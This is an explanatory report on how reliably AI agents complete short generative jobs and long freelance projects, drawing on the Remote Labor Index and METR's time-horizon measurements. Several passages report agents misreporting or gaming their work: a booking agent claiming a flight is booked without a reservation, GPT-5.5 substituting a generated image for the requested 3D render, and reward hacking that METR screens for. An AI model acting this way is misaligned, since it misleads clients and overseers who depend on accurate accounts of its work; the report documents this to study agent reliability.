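# Reliability of AI agents on short generative tasks and on long multi-step projects

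## What separates a one-shot generative task from a multi-step project?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out, and reading the result. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of text. The tools can be a web search, a command line, a drawing program or another AI model. Companies sell agents for programming, research and customer service, and researchers have tried them on jobs that clients once paid freelancers to do.

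An agent can often make a usable sound effect, logo or chart at the first attempt. But on whole commissioned projects, most of what agents deliver still falls short of professional quality, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). Length may explain the difference, but "short" is ambiguous, and much besides length changes as a job grows.

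"Agent" is also hard to define. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and compared OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would cover many programs. Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's definition is more useful here because it identifies what distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program, which is that the model's output, rather than a fixed script, determines what happens next.

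### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. The software around the model sends it this request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The software runs the command, adds the output to everything the model has received so far, and sends it all back. The model may then request an edit, followed by another look at the file. The cycle continues until the model returns a message with no tool request, such as one saying it has added the diagram. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

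In this design, the model works only from the text the software sends it each time. That text keeps growing, but every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The agent loses any detail left out of that version unless it is also saved in a file.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and this stopping rule doesn't test the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, though the airline's database may not contain a reservation.

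Everything around the model (the tools, instructions, memory, and loop) is called the scaffold or harness. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. A scaffold for office or design work often includes computer use, in which the agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see what changed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish tasks too soon as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers added a reset to the scaffold. Such fixes rely on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve. A poor result from an agent may therefore be due to the model or to an outdated scaffold.

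A direct call to an image or audio generator has none of this machinery. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, a program sends the image model a one-sentence request for a children's-book drawing of a vet listening to a baby otter's heartbeat, gets one image back, saves it and stops. The generator may do a lot internally, and developers can even set how much the image model plans before it renders, but the program still sends one request and receives one file. This is a one-shot generative task, in which a single finished output meets the request and little or no work follows.

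The term "one-shot" can be confusing because it has other uses. Sound designers call any single, non-repeating sound a one-shot. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, apply the term to projects that take people days, because the agent gets one prompt and no further conversation with the client.

An agent can also use a generator as one of its tools. OpenAI lets developers attach its image models to a general-purpose model, whose output determines when to draw and what. A one-shot generation can therefore be one step in a project, and even if that step produces a beautiful picture, the agent may still use the wrong picture, save it to the wrong file or make it the wrong size.

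### What counts as success, and as dependable success

In freelance work, the client writes a brief describing the work and usually supplies input files such as photographs or measurements. The freelancer hands over a deliverable, the file or set of files that makes up the finished job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects of this kind. An agent's work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, which is a good working definition of professional quality. Judges compare the agent's deliverable with the human freelancer's and forgive a small flaw if the human's version has the same one.

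The team first tried rubrics, which break a job into separate requirements for a judge to check. These were often not enough, especially in design, because clients accept or reject a deliverable as a whole, and one that met the listed requirements could still look amateurish.

An agent that can do a job to that standard once may not do it dependably. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds on three attempts in four therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance, by Anthropic's calculation, of succeeding all three times. The first probability matters to someone who can generate three sounds and keep the best, while the second matters to a company whose agent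 answers three customers who all expect a correct answer.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they perform. Suppose each succeeds on half of all attempts, but one always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. A manager could plan around the first agent much more easily because it always fails on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by scoring each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of that task. The first agent scores 1 on every task and the second scores 0. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the score measures repeatability and not ability. The paper includes three other properties in reliability: robustness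 to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results), and limits on the damage when the agent fails.

A long job also requires the agent to get many linked steps right within a single run, or to notice the bad ones and redo them. Reliability here covers both steadiness within one long run and steadiness across repeated runs of the same job.

### A sound effect and a pair of earbuds

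Two jobs from the *Remote Labor Index* show how wide the range is. One is a set of sound effects for a retro video game. Mazeika and colleagues list it among the agents' successes but do not describe how the agents made the sounds. The generators they list for their command-line agents produced images, speech and video, so the agents may have written code that synthesises the sound wave directly. They may also have used a dedicated sound generator. The tool described in ElevenLabs' *Sound effects* documentation, for example, turns a typed description, such as glass shattering on concrete, into one audio file of up to 30 seconds. With either method, each effect is one small file that anyone can check by playing it.

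In the other job, the client wanted to advertise a new design of wireless earbuds. The inputs were five photographs showing the earbuds from the back, front and top, the replaceable battery, and the charging case. The client asked for five short MP4 animations and 3D models of the earbuds and the case. Together, the animations had to show the silicone tips, the stem that swaps out for a fresh battery, the case, and the left and right markings. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported working 60 hours. After looking at the ten public projects in the collection, they attributed such long times to "fiddly details".

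The most obvious difference is that a multi-step project has more steps, and they depend on each other. To animate an object from a few photographs, for example, someone has to work out its shape, including surfaces that no photograph shows, and then handle the modelling, materials, lights, cameras, movement, rendering and export. An early choice can spoil a later step. If the object's stem and body are modelled as one piece, the battery cannot come off on camera, and anyone who discovers this in the fourth clip has to change the model and probably render the first three again.

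The agent must also keep track of the state of the work, such as which file is current, how large the case is, and which clips are done. Limited context windows make this difficult on long jobs. In late 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's engineers on agents that work in separate sessions, where "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Files help a great deal, since a saved 3D model preserves the shape of the earbuds even when that information is no longer in the agent's context. Notes help with the rest, if the agent writes and reads them.

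The files must also be consistent with each other. All five clips must show the same product, and it must match the 3D models. An agent that takes a shortcut by calling a video generator five times can end up with attractive clips of slightly different earbuds and no 3D model. Mazeika and colleagues saw this kind of inconsistency particularly when agents used generation tools. In one case, a house's appearance changed from one view to the next.

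Exact requirements also matter more in a multi-step project. The earbuds job is full of details with one right answer, such as which earbud gets the "L", while a laser zap can come out a little longer or brighter than planned and still work. One-shot tools can miss exact requirements too. ElevenLabs cautions that its newest model does not always follow a request for an exact number of repetitions, such as a triangle struck four times, but many game sounds need no such count.

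An agent can struggle with a project because it lacks specialist software, even if it understands the job. Professionals make 3D animations in large graphical programs, but an agent can use only the software its scaffold provides. Brand and Burnham note that one set-up in the original tests ran on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had installed more than 30 professional applications on its test desktop, including the 3D program Blender.

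Verification, which comes last, means finding out whether a deliverable is correct or acceptable. To check the earbuds, a reviewer has to watch five clips, open the models in suitable software, rotate them and compare them with the photographs. A quick look is not enough. In another project, a client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures and the 3D source behind them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator. The actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, and a reviewer could catch the substitution only by opening the model. Agents also tend to judge their own output too kindly, so the Center's set-up includes a critic, a second agent that inspects the deliverable and sends it back with faults to repair.

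### Four meanings of "short"

People who call the sound effect a short job and the earbuds a long one may be comparing how quickly a skilled person could do each job, how quickly the machine finishes it, how many actions it takes, or how many requirements it comes with. A job is often short by one of these measures and long by another.

Human working time and machine running time can differ greatly. An illustration can take a person days and an image generator seconds. Other tasks are quick for a skilled professional but still beyond the agents' abilities. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples. Machine time also depends partly on the limits set by whoever runs the test. The default limit for agents that used a graphical desktop was one hour per project in 2025, and the Center allowed up to 24 hours in 2026.

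The number of actions needed for the same task also varies. An agent with a command line can write one script that builds a whole scene in Blender, while an agent with a mouse might need hundreds of clicks to build it. A single action, such as the command that starts a render, can keep a machine busy for hours.

Counting written requirements ranks the projects differently again. The freelancer on another public project, an apartment redesign, reported 22 hours of work, little more than a third of the time for the earbuds, but the apartment brief lists far more requirements. They include three bathroom designs, each with at least three views, one of them from above and all at least 1,200 pixels on the long edge; six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, although the original plan was metric; and separate plans for lighting, plumbing, electrical equipment and floor finishes.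 The earbuds brief fits on half a page, but its request for "high-quality" animations implies dozens of requirements that the client never wrote down and would certainly notice if they were not met.

Comparing the sound effect with the earbuds doesn't show which of these differences causes agents to fail, because the two tasks differ in all of them. But each possible explanation predicts a different pattern of results. If the cause is the amount of time a human would need, success should fall steadily as the hours rise, whatever the kind of work. If small errors accumulate, the number of dependent actions should matter more than the hours. If the medium is the cause, agents should struggle even with brief jobs in 3D or video and do well on long ones in text and code. If exact requirements are the cause, a tool that easily draws a loosely described image should fail on a single image with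 twenty specifications. And if agents fail because they cannot see and repair their own faults, they should succeed even on a project of several days when a machine can check each piece of the work along the way.

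## Which freelance projects do agents complete to a client's standard?

The sound effects and the earbuds both come from the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks, for comparing AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, released it in October 2025. Scale AI said the benchmark uses freelance work because it gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. Each job has a brief, a price and a finished product, and at least one person has already completed it.

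### The projects and the judges

The index contains 240 projects in 23 of the 64 work categories on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The biggest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 jobs on the site, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They gathered 550 projects from these freelancers and threw out more than half. They then added a few dozen from elsewhere, mostly digital work they found online and used with the maker's permission.

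The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were much larger than the rest. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. All these figures come from the professionals, who often rounded them, and some prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work. Hours are missing for about one project in six.

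The team's exclusions affect how to read every score. They excluded physical work, teamwork, open-ended roles and anything that needs a conversation with the client. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Judges had to be able to view the work in a web browser, which ruled out projects such as desktop software. The team removed most legal work because it contained personal information, and content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs.

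That last exclusion makes agents look worse than they would on freelance work as a whole. Leaving out conversation with clients probably makes them look better, since an agent in this test never has to find out what a vague client wants. The team also edited the briefs so each one contains everything needed for the job. An automation rate of 10% on the index therefore does not mean agents could do 10% of the jobs on Upwork. Brand and Burnham similarly say that even an agent that did very well on these tasks might not be able to replace a designer or an architect, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

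Three judges independently give each of the agent's deliverables one of three grades: a reasonable client would reject it, would accept it, or would accept it and it is better than the professional's version. The majority decides the grade. The automation rate is the share of projects that get either accepting grade, so it counts work at least as good as the professional's.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94).

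The team's other checks are more informative. The team re-examined every deliverable the judges had accepted. Two authors also re-judged a random deliverable from each of 50 projects and found no case in which the judges had wrongly preferred the human's work. But with only 50 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, and every agent in the first round scored less than half that. The judges could have rejected a few good deliverables without this check finding any of them.

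The team also reports no test of a second freelancer working from the same brief with no chance to ask questions. The original professional's deliverable passes by definition because it sets the standard, and the team kept only projects that a professional had completed successfully. Some second freelancers would surely fail too, though it is hard to believe they would fail as often as the agents did.

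### The first results

Manus, a general-purpose agent, had the highest automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%. xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 2.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 1.7% and its ChatGPT agent 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. All of these models are now out of date.

Manus, the best agent, completed six of the 240 projects, and Gemini, the worst, completed two. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1% to 5% for Manus and about 0.2% to 3% for Gemini. With so few completed projects, the automation rates provide very little basis for ranking the six agents.

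For that reason the team also compared the agents with each other. Judges chose which of two agents' deliverables for the same project came closer to satisfying the brief. The team converted these choices into chess-style ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus got 509 and Gemini got 411, and newer models generally rated higher than older ones. So the agents were improving even though clients would have rejected nearly everything they made. However, these judgements were much less certain. Judges agreed on 57% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance.

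The successes were mostly creative work, especially with sound and images. Besides the game sound effects, agents separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment in a recording and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also made logos and advertisements. One client wanted two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook with photographs of its dishes, a slogan, a 20% discount and a coupon code. The advertisements had to contain exact text, and Manus produced them to the client's standard, so agents could complete at least some jobs with exact requirements.

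Agents also succeeded at writing reports, collecting data from websites, and writing code for interactive charts. In one of the public briefs for a charting job, the client wanted a web dashboard about the World Happiness Report, with a map that shades each country by its score and a second chart that highlights the same country when a visitor selects it. An agent can do all of that in code, and the data come in a single spreadsheet.

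The first results are weak evidence that agents can do audio, images and simple code but not 3D, video or architecture, though this may be roughly right. The six main entries had 25 acceptances between them, and several may be the same easy project completed by different agents. The paper also gives no success rate for each kind of work, so the several audio jobs that agents completed don't show that they are reliable at audio. Some of the failures were in audio too, including voice-overs that sounded robotic.

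The failures are better documented, simply because there were so many. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault:

- Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables. Some agents submitted childlike drawings built from basic geometric shapes, and some web games worked but had amateurish graphics.
- Incomplete work affected 35.7%. One client ordered a video of eight minutes and got eight seconds.
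- Corrupted files affected 17.6%, including empty files and files in formats that the client could not use.
- Inconsistencies between files affected 14.8%, like the house whose appearance changed from view to view.

A deliverable can have several faults, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The true rates are probably higher, because the team told judges to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and because judges can't assess a drawing in a file that won't open.

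Between 36% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete, corrupted or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. These faults are unrelated to taste or skill, and a person or a short program could detect an empty file or an eight-second video almost immediately. This suggests that better software and some checking could fix many of the faults that made agents fail projects in 2025. The agents might still have failed those projects, since a complete video might also have looked bad.

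### The July 2026 results

By July 2026 the scores were much higher. The Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% (15 of 240 projects) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% (20 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic. The best score published before this round was 4.2% (10 projects), for Claude Opus 4.6.

The first reports gave a slightly different figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model when the team had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from iFeng, adds that the Center considered the missing projects evenly spread across fields and levels of difficulty.

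The Center's page now lists a rate of 15.8%, with no explanation for the change from 16.1%. The team may have finished the evaluation later, with Fable 5 completing three of the remaining 22 projects. That would fit the figures, since 16.1% of 218 projects is 35 successes and 15.8% of 240 is 38. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about what agents can do.

Fable 5's lead over the other two models is probably not due to chance. It succeeded on 38 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21% for its success rate, compared with 5% to 13% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could easily be due to chance.

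The Center illustrates the results with three projects in media where agents had struggled. In one, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of its emerald-cut stone (a rectangle). The job was to make a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold from a photograph and a table of specifications. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier agents' attempts and looked convincing at a glance, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded in a way the Center called unprofessional.

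The second project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The client supplied only a recording of the voice-over, so the agent had to invent every image and fit the movement to the speech. The newer models produced animation that was smoother and better synchronized with the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what looks like the same job in 2025.

The third was the apartment redesign, which the agents had to start from a scan of the official property drawing, photographs and measurements. Newer AI models again produced more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best.

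The Center says a client would reject all three of Fable 5's deliverables, so the automation rate does not reflect a good deal of progress. It counts the ring with bad prongs as a failure, just like an empty file, although a jeweller might be able to fix the prongs quickly and could do nothing with the file. If many of Fable 5's rejected deliverables are nearly good enough, a small improvement could make a lot of them acceptable at once, and the current rate would not predict that jump. The Center does not report how many are close to acceptable.

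Work that comes close to the client's standard is also harder to judge. The ring's main fault, for example, appears only on a close look. In 2025 judges needed only 11 minutes on average, because most deliverables had obvious errors. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less as the work improved, but thought more experienced judges and longer inspections could make up for this.

The Center's July report does not list the 38 projects Fable 5 completed or break them down by kind of work. It mentions digital art and coding as work that current models finish in minutes. This fits the pattern from 2025, but a passing mention of two fields is not enough to show that the pattern still holds. The figures also don't show whether Fable 5 would complete the same 38 projects again, because each score is based on one deliverable per project.

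Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the test. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks and standard differ from those of the index, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would score on it, but it does make it unlikely that they can already do professional work dependably.

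### How much of the rise comes from better models

The share of projects completed to a client's standard rose sixfold in about nine months, from 2.5% to 15.8%. The models changed during that time, but the team also gave the agents better tools, more time, more money and a reviewer.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's computer-use scaffold, the OpenHands command-line scaffold, or the vendor's own agent | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, both with computer use added |
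| Time limit per project | One hour by default for computer-use agents | 24 hours |
| AI spending per project | $2.34 on average, always under $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before delivery | Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to check its own output | A separate critic agent |

The early set-up probably held the agents back, partly because it lacked software, which Brand and Burnham criticised. The new desktop has more applications, and a project can use a powerful Nvidia graphics processor when it needs one for work such as rendering. This answers only part of the criticism, because the new desktop also runs Linux and the programs that the Center names are free alternatives, such as GIMP instead of Photoshop and FreeCAD instead of Fusion 360. A human freelancer switching to these might do worse work too, at least for the first few weeks.

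An agent's scaffold can affect how many projects it completes. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two scaffolds, a command line and a graphical desktop. It completed four projects (1.7%) with the command line and two (0.8%) with the desktop. The result is surprising because the desktop gave the model more ways to work. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of computer use.

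The best evidence that the models themselves improved is the comparison between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both ran in Claude Code with a critic and the same time limit. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5 had three times the budget because it costs more per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which companies charge for AI), but the Center set both budgets to let most projects finish before the money ran out. Some of the gap might still come from the extra spending, but probably not all of it.

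The Center reported no such comparison for the rise since 2025, either of an old model in the new set-up or of a new model in the old one. It says that the critic improved results in practice, but it gives no score without the critic. The results suggest that changes in models and set-ups together raised the score about sixfold, but nobody knows how much each contributed. A run of Sonnet 4.5 with 24 hours, a $50 budget and a critic would have largely answered that.

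The division may not matter to someone who only wants to know what agents can do today, since buyers get the model and the scaffold together, and the July set-up uses the same coding agents that developers use every day. It matters more for predictions. An improvement from extending the time limit from one hour to 24 will not happen again, because a further extension to 24 days is unlikely to help as much. Steadily improving models could keep raising the score for longer.

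In 2025, a typical agent attempt cost about as much as a cup of coffee, so a client lost very little when it failed. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would cost about $950 in AI use, because fewer than one attempt in six succeeds. A human's work on the average project in the index cost $633. The $950 figure is an upper limit, since most attempts don't use the whole budget, and a client who knew which jobs suit agents would pay much less. But it leaves out the work of opening the files to find the good deliverable among the five or so bad ones.

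### What clients are paying for

Clients' hiring could in principle show which work agents do well. If people stop hiring freelancers for logos, for example, AI-generated logos may be good enough. *Work at the Frontier*, a study of the freelance market published by OpenAI and Upwork in November 2026, describes demand shifting between services as people use AI more, with clients asking for AI in a wider range of work and combining tasks in new ways.

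AI-related jobs on Upwork also tend to involve more work than other jobs, but they pay about the same per hour. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), a short business article, gives the study's main figures. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others, after the researchers adjusted for the type of work and the month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than other hourly contracts.

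One explanation is that clients now do small jobs with AI and hire people for the large, complicated ones. Another is that AI-related jobs are bigger by nature. Connecting a company's customer records to a chatbot, for example, takes longer than a typical scripting job. The figures fit both explanations, and the study, which covers data up to April 2026, reports only associations, so it cannot distinguish between them.

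Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelancers' shrinking side income, cites an analysis by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. The number of postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation.

The fall in demand for writing makes sense, given that Mazeika and colleagues left most writing out of their index because AI could already do so much of it. Demand for IT and networking fell almost as far, but this is harder to explain the same way because the index has no projects in that category and so provides no evidence that agents can do the work. Demand fell in 11 of 12 categories, which also suggests that something affected the whole marketplace, such as the economy or competition from other sites, in addition to any effect AI had on each kind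 of work.

Small contracts show even more clearly that demand for freelancers can fall when agents don't do every job as well as they do. In early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are that small, since their median price is $200, and agents still fail most of the index.

Clients may have stopped posting jobs because they don't need work as good as a freelancer's. Someone who would once have paid $80 for a poster may be happy with a worse one that costs nothing. Clients may also get better results than the index would predict, because they can look at a draft, complain and ask for another, while the agents in the first round got one set of instructions and were told not to ask questions. In either case, clients weigh price and convenience as well as quality, and when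 they don't post a job, there is no deliverable to judge.

Poor-quality AI work can increase demand for freelancers. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a finding from *The Guardian* that listings for cleaning up AI-made work had risen by 87%. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for it. Clients who post these jobs have already tried AI and found that the result needs repair, but a count of postings doesn't separate these jobs from other new work for humans.

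## Does the length of a job predict whether an agent succeeds?

Most of the freelance projects that agents fail would take a professional many hours, so they may be hard because they are long. The best evidence that length matters comes from software. METR, a non-profit research group, times skilled people on programming tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

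### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail. The tasks take a person between a few seconds and 30 hours.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

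Next, the agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. The agent's own running time doesn't affect the result, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It is equivalent to

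*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1. On a one-hour task, *t*/*h* is 1/4, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%. On a 16-hour task it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a *β* of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, because its success rate changes more gradually with task length. The two models would look identical on a chart of 50% horizons, but the first would be much more dependable on short tasks.

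The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, though, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. METR (2026) warned in a January note that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers the success rate it predicts for short tasks, even if the model does as well on them as before.

A model can succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a similar pattern in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In 83%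 of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the outcome depended only on the model, the task's length and chance.

Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, even within METR's fairly uniform collection. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. This definition selects jobs in which one step depends on another, which was one difference between the earbuds project and a set of sound effects.

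### From minutes to more than 12 hours

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered 12 leading models released since 2019. The models' 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, had doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

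These early estimates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file. Less than three months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this estimate made her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year look much too cautious. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

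The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for such a model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks.

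Even results on very short tasks can change the estimated horizon. METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few careless failures no longer flattened the curve. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

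METR published its next assessment on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

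Both additions bring new difficulties. METR had to estimate how long people would need for the new long tasks, and a program can't simply mark an open-ended task as a pass or a fail. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Although some abilities were still improving exponentially, these results suggest that length is not the only obstacle. Grading an argument, for example, is a short task, but there is no automatic way to check whether the grade is right.

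### How well length predicts success in software

On METR's tasks, length is a good predictor of success. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption more carefully by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI models' results and allowing the relationship to curve. Their statistical models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did, on all 12 of their measures.

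Their line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was not much harder for the models than one that takes three. Extending the models' horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for models from the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the straight and bent lines give almost the same results. But Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the line could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks available, so the pattern up to 30 hours may not hold for jobs of several weeks.

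The human times are another source of error. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours could really take three. METR thinks the times listed for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

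ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, calculated how the same uncertainty in the human times affects the final horizon estimates. Random errors widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If all the human times were too long or too short by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

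METR counts only people's successful attempts when it measures how long a task takes, which lowers its horizon estimates, counteracting the overestimates. If three out of four people give up on a task, the fourth person's time makes the task look easier than it is. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

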